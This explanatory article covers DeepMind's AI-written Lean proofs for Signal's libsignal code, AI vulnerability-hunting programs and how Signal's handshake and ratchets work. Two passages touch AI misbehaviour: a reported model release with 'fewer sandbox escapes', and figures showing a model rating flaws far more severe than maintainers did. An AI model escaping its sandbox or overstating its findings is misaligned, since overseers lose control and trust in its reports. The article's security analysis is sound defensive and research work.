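# AI-written formal proofs as a defense against AI-discovered software flaws: the verification of Signal

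## Proving software correct, and what DeepMind announced

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input the statement covers. Alan Turing wrote about checking a routine in 1949, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare laid the logical foundations in the late 1960s. Engineers have used it sparingly, because a proof about a real program usually took far more expert labor than writing the program itself. On 10 November 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had written such proofs for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks.

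### Testing and proof

Programmers usually gain confidence in software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Reviewers also read the code, and specialists, now with help from AI systems, look for vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use. These methods find real flaws but cannot establish that none remain. A small function that accepts two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A messaging program has far more possible inputs, because it receives streams of messages of any length, in any order, and some of the messages may be forged.

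A proof covers all the cases at once. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), so the sum of two even numbers is always even, and there is no need to check individual pairs. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to programs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, the technical paper behind DeepMind's announcement, argue that hunting for bugs after the fact has inherent limits even with advanced AI, whereas a proof "rules out every bug or attack that would violate those properties". "Those properties" are the ones that somebody wrote down beforehand, so a verified program can still contain flaws that violate none of them.

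Cryptographic code is a natural candidate for formal proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that the code people run rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a published standard, because engineers optimize it for speed and for particular processors. A single arithmetic slip or missing bounds check can then undo a sound design. Microsoft's researchers still regard testing and auditing as essential. Tests can expose a mistake in the property being proved, or a fault in a part of the system that no proof covers.

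### Specification, proof and kernel

Verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or prevent. Writing one is harder than it sounds. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each as often as before, for a proof to guarantee what a customer would expect. Security properties are even harder to specify. "Nobody but the recipient can read this message" has no definite meaning until someone defines what an attacker can see, alter and steal.

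Finding the midpoint of two whole numbers, low and high, is a small enough task to follow from specification to proof. Programs do it constantly, for instance when they search a sorted list by halving it over and over. The obvious formula is (low + high)/2, rounded down. Its specification might be that whenever low ≤ high, the result lies between the two. The proof is short. Since low ≤ high,

2 · low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 · high,

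and halving every term gives low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high. Rounding down cannot push the result below low, because low is itself a whole number.

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write arguments like this one and a computer checks each step. DeepMind used Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Leo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking software, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, and mathematicians later took it up in large numbers. The midpoint result looks like this in Lean:

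```
theorem midpoint_between (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the specification: for all integers low and high with low ≤ high, both inequalities hold (∧ means "and"). The proof is the single word `omega`, which calls a program that searches for an argument in simple arithmetic and writes it out as a chain of elementary steps. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof, then checks each step. If a bug in the program produces a bad step, the kernel rejects the proof. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the program or whoever wrote the proof. Programmers outside the core project have also written their own Lean kernels, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

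This division of labor is what makes AI-written proofs worth having. A language model can produce fluent nonsense that a tired referee might let through in an ordinary mathematical paper, but the kernel applies the same checks every time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an essay from April 2026, lists some results that followed once models became good at writing such proofs. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with solutions that Lean had checked. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, another language for writing proofs about programs, and had over 100,000 lines of checked proof within weeks. DeepMind's AlphaProof had earlier reached the olympiad's silver-medal cutoff with 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof Code differs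 from that system in proving theorems about programs rather than mathematics.

### A correct proof about the wrong machine

The midpoint theorem is true, and a program that relies on it can still fail. `Int` in Lean stands for the ideal integers, which have no largest member. A 32-bit signed integer in a computer can only take values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Let low and high both be 1,500,000,000. Their sum is 3,000,000,000, which does not fit, so the processor keeps only the lowest 32 binary digits. For this sum that amounts to subtracting 2^32:

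1,500,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,294,967,296.

Half of this is −647,483,648, but the midpoint of two equal numbers should be that same number. A program that used the result as a position in a list would try to read far outside the list. Tests on lists of ten or ten thousand entries would still pass.

The theorem becomes false if `Int` is replaced with `Int32`, Lean's type for 32-bit signed integers, so no prover, human or AI, will find a proof that the kernel accepts. The programmer can fix the code by computing low + (high − low)/2 instead. For non-negative inputs with low ≤ high, every intermediate result then stays within the permitted range. With 1,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the old formula overflows at the same sum of three billion, while the new one adds 500,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 and gets the right answer. Alternatively, the programmer can keep the code and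 narrow the specification to non-negative inputs whose sum is at most 2,147,483,647. That makes the theorem true again, but somebody then has to prove that every other part of the program that calls the function keeps its inputs within those limits.

A proof about software is therefore a proof about a model of the machine, and it is only as reliable as that model is accurate. Even for this one line of arithmetic, the choice of model is not obvious. C does not define the result of signed overflow. In Rust, under default settings, the same source code stops with an error in a debug build and wraps around to the negative number in an optimized one. Anyone who reasons about source code has to make assumptions about how the compiler will translate it.

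One way round this is to reason about the machine instructions that the processor executes, using a written description of what each instruction does. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that appeared on 28 November, describes both the cryptographic algorithms and the processors' instruction sets in Lean, and proves that its low-level code computes what the algorithm prescribes. DeepMind's researchers took the same approach for Signal. They described AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use, in about 8,000 lines, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (anoni.net community, 2026), which takes the figure from the paper. The compiler then no longer has to be trusted, but the description of the processor does. An error in those 8,000 lines could bring back the midpoint problem on a larger scale,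 because the theorems would hold for the processor described and not for the real one.

### Signal and libsignal

Signal is a free messaging app from the nonprofit Signal Technology Foundation. It encrypts messages end to end, which means the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Signal's servers pass along data that nobody at Signal can read, and they store little about users. In a subpoena from October 2026, a US grand jury sought account information for four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and for that one, according to the anoni.net community, Signal handed over the time it was created and the date it last connected. This design relies heavily on the code in users' devices. If that code mishandles a key, careful server operation may not help.

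Much of that code is in libsignal, a library that Signal's engineers write mostly in Rust to implement the Signal protocol. Two devices using the protocol agree on a first shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH, then keep changing their message keys through a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press, names WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger as other apps that protect conversations with some variant of the protocol.

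DeepMind's proofs concern libsignal, not all these apps. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) points out that WhatsApp runs its own software and that the result adds nothing to what was known about WhatsApp. Some of the press got this wrong, including 9to5Mac, whose headline said the analysis proved WhatsApp's encryption secure as well as Signal's. Antipov mentions independent research from 2026 that found discrepancies between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web, so the distinction is more than a formality. Libsignal itself also keeps changing. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), a September paper on models of Signal and WhatsApp, cites version 0.88.1 of the library, while DeepMind verified version 0.105.4.

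### The announcement of 10 November 2026

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced the result on DeepMind's website in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. Gemini is Google's family of AI models. The technical paper has the same date and nine authors, all at Google and six of them at DeepMind. In it, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe AlphaProof Code as a system of several AI agents. One helps people write specifications in Lean. A team of prover agents, which are AI models that use tools to write proofs Lean will accept, then tries to prove the specifications against the description of AArch64. The researchers used the system to prove, among other things, that messages already sent stay secret if someone later steals keys. The proofs apply to one-to-one conversations in a small test program built around libsignal.

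Five people guided the agents for four weeks. According to the anoni.net community, the researchers wrote none of the proofs by hand. They focused on the specifications, working with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical statements, and human experts reviewed every statement.

DeepMind has published three figures for the length of the proofs. The短 description attached to its web page gives "over three million lines" of Lean. The post itself gives over six million, in a passage that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, and the paper gives about 6.5 million, which is consistent with the post. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier stage of the project or come from a different way of counting. The paper's figure, which most of the press used, is the one to use.

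Within hours, Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked who was going to read all 6.5 million lines, which would fill 650 paperbacks by his estimate of about 10,000 lines each. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks them. People do have to read what the kernel takes as given, namely the specifications and the description of the processor. Chaudhuri and colleagues put this at about 26,000 lines, or fewer than three paperbacks. It is still a lot to read, and it is hard, because a proof can go through despite a mistake there. The theorem then means less than everybody supposed, as when an empty list passes for a sorted one. The 6.5 million figure measures how much argument the agents produced, but it is little guide to how strong the conclusion is, since a shorter proof of the same theorems would be just as good.

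Chaudhuri and colleagues claim the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to "the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation". DeepMind was not the first to prove properties of machine code or of protocol implementations. Nasrabadi (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations, for ARM processors among others. The work on SymCrypt at Microsoft concerns cryptographic algorithms, which protocols use as components, and most earlier research on protocols like Signal's covered only the design. DeepMind can claim to be the first to prove the security guarantees of a whole protocol for code that people already depend on and that nobody rewrote to make the proof easier.

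DeepMind's blog post goes further than the paper, claiming that no widely deployed protocol like Signal had ever had its implementation formally verified, with or without AI. This claim is easier to dispute because it depends on how much of an implementation a proof must cover to count, and DeepMind's own proofs leave out parts of libsignal. The paper's narrower claim is safer to repeat. The researchers also had earlier work to build on, since others had verified parts of Signal without AI, as VPNLab notes.

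Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said in a statement included in DeepMind's post that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the privacy guarantees of Signal's code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the expanded verification had increased his confidence. That seems about the right strength, because the work gave Signal's engineers a better reason for something they already believed. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered, so Signal had nothing to repair and its users have no settings to change.

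Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems, after decades in which it was too expensive for most of them. If they are right, this matters well beyond Signal, because AI systems can now find flaws quickly, and both attackers and defenders can use them. Signal was a favorable place to start because researchers had studied its protocol for years and had a fairly exact idea of what it should guarantee. Most software has not been studied or specified this closely. How far can AI-written proofs protect the programs people depend on, given what the proofs assume and what they cost?

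## What AI systems have found in software

AI-written proofs matter more now that flaws in ordinary code are easier to find. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report that the AI company Anthropic published in May, software security used to be limited by how fast new vulnerabilities could be found, and is now limited by how fast people can check, report and repair the ones that AI finds.

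Published counts measure different stages of that work, so the same project can truthfully report tens of thousands of findings and a few hundred repairs. An AI system first produces a candidate, a place in the code where it suspects a flaw. Someone then has to reproduce the problem, judge whether an attacker could use it, and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, which users may or may not install.

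### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024 Google announced the agent's first find in real software, a buffer overflow in the database engine SQLite, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside for some data. In July 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep and Google's threat analysts had identified another critical flaw in SQLite, known only to attackers who were about to use it, and had prevented the attack. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to explain how Big Sleep did it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell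 how to divide the credit between the agent and the analysts.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which gives better evidence because the organizers knew what flaws there were to find. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real projects written in C and Java. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, and that a patch took 45 minutes on average.

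DARPA has published two sets of success rates for the same event. The presentation reports that the systems found 77% of the 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%, which are consistent with dividing by 63, the number of challenges in the final according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Both sets of rates are much higher than those from the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

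Every team missed the other 16 flaws. DARPA could count them only because its own people had planted them, so there is no such count of the flaws that every scanner misses in ordinary code.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java, and supplied 11 patches for them. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million more in prizes for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they found 83 more vulnerabilities before this work ended in March 2026.

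The most quoted figure from the contest is a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it, assessing someone else's report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing one flaw. In the final, the teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models and found 72 distinct flaws, counting both planted and real ones, which works out to roughly $5,000 per flaw. All seven teams searched the same code, so one team working alone would probably have spent less per flaw. Even $5,000 is modest compared with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

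### OpenAI's and Anthropic's scanners

OpenAI has sold this kind of search as a product. Its *Introducing Aardvark* presented a security research agent running on GPT-5. In March 2026 the company renamed it Codex Security and built it into Codex, its programming tool. The agent reads a project's code and builds a threat model, a description of what the program does, which parts it trusts and where an attacker could reach it. It then looks for vulnerabilities, tries them out in an isolated environment and proposes patches.

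Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits, which are recorded changes to code. It flagged 792 critical vulnerabilities, as The Decoder reported, and more than 10,000 of high severity, according to SecurityWeek. By then, OpenAI's reports to open-source projects had led to only 14 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The rest may still be real, since a company that fixes a flaw in its own private code seldom has a reason to publish an entry, but outsiders have to take most of the total on trust. OpenAI's own examples include several memory errors and a way around two-factor authentication. The company also said it had cut false alarms by more than half during testing, though readers can't work out from that figure how many remain.

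In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic (2026) said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 22 May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most details of the partners' findings remain private, because publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers.

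While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla has little reason to repair code that works, so its fixes are stronger evidence of real flaws than a model's list of suspected ones. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its engineers judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

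Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes running totals for this work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, reproduces the May counts, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
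| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

The November total for reports is lower than October's because Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to be duplicates of others (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The search continues with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and says is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

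Most of the flaws that Anthropic has made public are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has set aside, or keeps using memory it has already released. Several begin with an arithmetic overflow, as in the midpoint example. Rust, libsignal's main language, prevents most memory errors in ordinary code. Claude models also found code in some cryptographic libraries that accepted signatures or certificates it should have rejected, including one flaw, now patched, in a library that billions of devices use. These findings matter more for a library like libsignal because a memory-safe language does not prevent such mistakes. The program runs normally but gives the wrong answer, and only a proof against a specification can rule that out.

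### Who confirmed the findings

Anthropic sends many of its candidate findings to six outside security firms it has hired. They reproduce each problem, assess how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

That percentage does not apply to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious first. The "confirmed" flaws also include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, partly because some maintainers asked to receive findings that way, and it warns that these reports may contain false positives.

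Outside critics have found problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that about five months into the project, Anthropic's headline count was 421 patched flaws, but its public ledger of individual findings showed only 202. Garrity also reported that, of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The well-known file-transfer tool curl received five reports. Its developers judged three to be false, one to be an ordinary bug, and one to be a vulnerability.

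Anthropic's own firms had already noticed the exaggerated severity. In May, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (about 91%) as real but agreed with the severity rating of only 1,094 (about 62%). So the model is much better at identifying flaws than at rating their severity, which is a problem for maintainers, who need the rating to decide what to fix first.

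Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected more strongly that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. His complaints about patching and data are now somewhat weaker, since known patches rose from 97 to 629 between May and November and Anthropic now publishes details of a finding once its disclosure period ends. Despite his criticisms, Garrity calls AI tools incredibly valuable for discovering vulnerabilities.

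The 629 patches are the program's most reliable figure, because maintainers are volunteers or work for other organizations and gain nothing by agreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic describes patches as a slow measure, but a more reliable one than the firms' confirmations. A few hundred repaired flaws are far fewer than 37,966, but still a remarkable result for a search that one company started about a year earlier.

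### From a report to an installed patch

On 2 November Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported. The figure is low partly because many of the reports were recent, and partly because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher. But the people who receive these reports are also badly overloaded. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports that other people had generated with AI. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, heard the same from software vendors' security teams in June. A false report can take as long to investigate as a true one, and the investigator does not know at the start which it is.

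Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw. Later counts suggest that many flaws waited much longer. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of those patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the early reports would still have had no known patch. This is a rough estimate, because some reports were surely false or duplicates and some patches went unannounced. The two-week average presumably excludes flaws that had not yet been patched.

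Researchers who report a flaw usually keep the details private for a fixed period. Google's Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the details. The trial, which also covers Big Sleep's reports, is meant to get fixes to users sooner. Anthropic has also used a 90-day limit. From January 2027 it plans to allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter limit makes sense if attackers with AI are likely to find the same flaw soon, but it gives overloaded maintainers a third of the time to fix it.

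AI systems can also write patches. In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that does this. By then it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and human researchers had reviewed each patch before submitting it. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, which has sent maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports since October 2026.

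Repairs go faster when the people who scan the code also own it. Anthropic's commercial tool, Claude Security, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and the company attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code. In open-source work, review therefore probably delays repairs more than writing the patch does, because someone who knows the project has to decide that the change is right and will not break anything else, and volunteers have limited time for that.

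A patch protects users only once they install it, and the number of patches is growing quickly. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to turn on automatic updates where they can. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, it also points out that some older equipment no longer receives updates, so its owners will have to replace it or bring it back into support. If developers completed a proof before release, as AlphaProof Code might one day allow, there would be no flaws to report or patches to install for the properties it covers.

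### Attacks in the fall of 2026

Attackers can also use AI to look for new flaws. In May 2026 Google traced a zero-day, a flaw unknown to defenders, to AI-assisted work by attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that for every such case "there are probably many more out there" (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026). This is an expert's guess, but a reasonable one, since attackers do not announce how they found a flaw. The same article describes North Korean and Chinese state hackers experimenting with AI to exploit vulnerabilities.

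The attacks that officials reported in the fall mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that cyber incidents might see an unprecedented rise in the coming months. Officials pointed to the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported on the NCSC's website that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using software, made for authorized security testing, that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. They combined it with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

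*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. An AI agent can keep testing until it has tried every entry point in a large network, so within minutes it may find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that people had overlooked for years. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, it considered it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes.

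On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The warning describes campaigns since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI's listed signs of an AI-driven attack include rapid changes to failed requests and the use of passwords or keys that the attacker finds during the intrusion. The FBI did not name the targeted agencies. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a figure, so the American evidence confirms that such attacks are happening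 but does not show how fast they are growing.

Better proofs about code would have stopped few of these attacks. A program meets its specification when it lets in an intruder who has a stolen password, and a correct new version does not protect an organization that still runs an old one with a known flaw. The fall attacks are therefore strong evidence that AI makes intrusions easier, but weak evidence that attackers are already using many AI-discovered flaws.

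On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute has built for testing AI models. Nobody had planted a flaw in the network for the models to use, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC now advises organizations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

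## What "secure" means in the Signal proofs

Signal's designers expected attackers to control the network between two phones and occasionally steal keys from one of them. To prove that the protocol withstands such attackers, DeepMind's researchers first had to define what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, the attacker in their theorems fully controls Signal's servers and the network between the phones, and can also steal long-term keys or everything the protocol has stored on one side of the conversation.

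No protocol can protect a message from someone who already has its key. Each theorem therefore has to specify which keys an attacker can steal and when, and which messages stay secure despite those thefts. These details depend on how Signal produces its keys.

### The PQXDH handshake

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob while his phone is switched off. His phone has already left a bundle of public keys on Signal's server so that she can. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Protocol bundle*, part of a separate effort to describe Signal's handshake in Lean, lists the bundle's contents as an identity key, a signed prekey, a one-time prekey, a post-quantum prekey and the signatures that go with them. Bob keeps his identity key for years. His phone replaces the signed prekey from time to time and uses each one-time prekey once. Every public key has a private counterpart that stays on the phone.

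Two people can turn such keys into a shared secret using a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. In a toy version, each person raises 5 to the power of a private number and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice picks 6 and publishes 5^6 mod 23 = 8. Bob picks 15 and publishes 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Alice then computes 19^6 mod 23, Bob computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but needs one of the private numbers to compute the 2. With numbers this small, trial and error finds a private number in seconds. Signal uses an elliptic curve on which the same search is infeasible for conventional computers, though a large enough quantum computer could do it.

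Alice's phone fetches the bundle and checks Bob's signatures on the prekeys. If a signature is invalid, the phone stops. Otherwise it creates an ephemeral key, which it uses only for this handshake, and computes up to four Diffie-Hellman results.

| Result | Alice's key | Bob's key | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH1 | identity | signed prekey | ties the secret to Alice |
| DH2 | ephemeral | identity | ties the secret to Bob |
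| DH3 | ephemeral | signed prekey | stays secret if both identity keys leak later |
| DH4 | ephemeral | one-time prekey | Bob's phone deletes its private half after one use |

If the server has run out of Bob's one-time prekeys, the phones do without DH4.

A fifth secret, SS, comes from a key encapsulation mechanism. Alice's phone uses Bob's post-quantum prekey to generate SS together with a ciphertext, and only Bob's private key can recover SS from that ciphertext. The mechanism belongs to the Kyber family, which the United States has standardized as ML-KEM, and nobody knows a quantum algorithm that breaks it. The phone then combines everything, in the formula that the OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* gives:

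SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

The sign ‖ joins the values end to end, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its input into a key that looks random. Alice's phone deletes the ephemeral private key and sends Bob the matching public key, the ciphertext and a first encrypted message. When Bob's phone comes back on, it computes the same five values and gets the same SK.

An attacker who lacks even one of the five inputs cannot compute SK. A future quantum computer could recover all four Diffie-Hellman results from recorded traffic but would still lack SS. If someone finds a weakness in Kyber, which is much newer, the Diffie-Hellman results still protect the key against today's computers.

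### A new key for every message

If the phones encrypted the whole conversation with SK, anyone who stole SK could read every message. Signal's Double Ratchet avoids this by changing the keys in two ways.

One is a chain. For each message, the phone feeds its current chain value into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, and deletes the old value. A toy one-way function squares a four-digit number, writes the result with eight digits and keeps the middle four. If the value at step 4 is 5731, the chain continues like this:

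- 5731² = 32844361, so step 5 is 8443
- 8443² = 71284249, so step 6 is 2842
- 2842² = 08076964, so step 7 is 0769

A thief who copies the phone's memory at step 5 gets 8443 and can compute 2842, 0769 and every later value. To get back to step 4, the thief has to find a number whose square has 8443 in the middle. There are only 10,000 numbers to try in this example, but a real chain value has 256 bits, so there are 2^256 possible values, a number with 78 digits.

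Signal also derives a separate message key from each chain value and uses that key for one message. If message 3 is late, Bob's phone can keep the key for message 3 without keeping the chain value, which could also be used to decrypt the messages after it.

The thief can compute every later key in a chain, so the phones need a secret that the thief has not seen. They get one by repeating the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the phone that answers makes a new key pair and sends the public half with its message. Both phones mix the new shared secret into their keys and start a new chain.

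Recovery has to wait until Alice's phone picks a new private number. Suppose the thief copied her phone while her private number was 6, and Bob now replies with a new public number, 19. The thief can compute 19^6 mod 23 = 2, just as Alice does, and read Bob's reply. When Alice writes back, her phone picks a new private number, 9, and sends 5^9 mod 23 = 11. The shared secret becomes 19^9 mod 23 = 10. The thief has the old 6 and can see 11 and 19, but now needs either Alice's 9 or Bob's private number. At real key sizes, the thief can't compute either one, and is locked out from this message on.

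This works only if the thief just listens. Someone who holds Alice's stolen keys and also controls the network could substitute their own public numbers during the exchange and keep access to the conversation.

The Triple Ratchet adds a third mechanism, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), which Signal announced in October 2025. SPQR refreshes keys with ML-KEM, as the Double Ratchet does with Diffie-Hellman. ML-KEM's public keys are more than a thousand bytes long, compared with 32 for an elliptic-curve key, so Signal sends them in pieces with ordinary messages. Each final message key combines a key from the Double Ratchet with one from SPQR, so an attacker needs both to derive it.

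### The four properties

Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties in the summary of their paper: handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

Handshake secrecy means that an attacker who can read and alter all network traffic still cannot learn the key SK that Alice and Bob agree on. The theorem has to exclude thefts that would trivially reveal SK, such as copying Alice's ephemeral private key before her phone deletes it.

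Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, the holder of Alice's identity key really sent it to Bob. DeepMind's theorems assume that both parties have each other's correct identity keys from the start. In February, Symbolic Software (2026), the company that develops the protocol checker Verifpal, dropped this assumption in a model of Signal by letting the attacker replace both identity keys in transit. All six properties in the model failed, confidentiality as well as authentication, for all three messages. The company calls this the expected result, because changing keys doesn't help two people who have each set up a secure channel to an impostor.

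Forward secrecy means that earlier messages stay secret after a theft. In the chain above, a theft at step 5 leaves messages 1 to 4 safe, provided the phone has already deleted their keys. If message 3 is still on its way, its key is in memory and the thief gets it too. A correct definition has to make an exception for messages that haven't arrived yet.

Post-compromise security means that secrecy returns after an attacker steals the keys. The theorem assumes that the attacker does not actively interfere with the next key update. That is reasonable if border guards copied someone's phone once and handed it back, but less so if the person's network provider works with the thieves.

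### Symbolic and computational models

These definitions don't specify what it means for an attacker to "learn" something. Cryptographers have two standard ways to define this, and DeepMind's agents proved theorems under both.

A symbolic model treats cryptographic operations as perfect. Messages are formulas, and the attacker can only combine them according to fixed rules. For example, the attacker can derive m from the encrypted message enc(k, m) only with the key k. A proof of secrecy shows that no sequence of permitted steps, however long, reveals the secret to the attacker. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced this approach in the early 1980s. It is good at exposing logical mistakes, such as a missing check or a message that the attacker can replay in another conversation.

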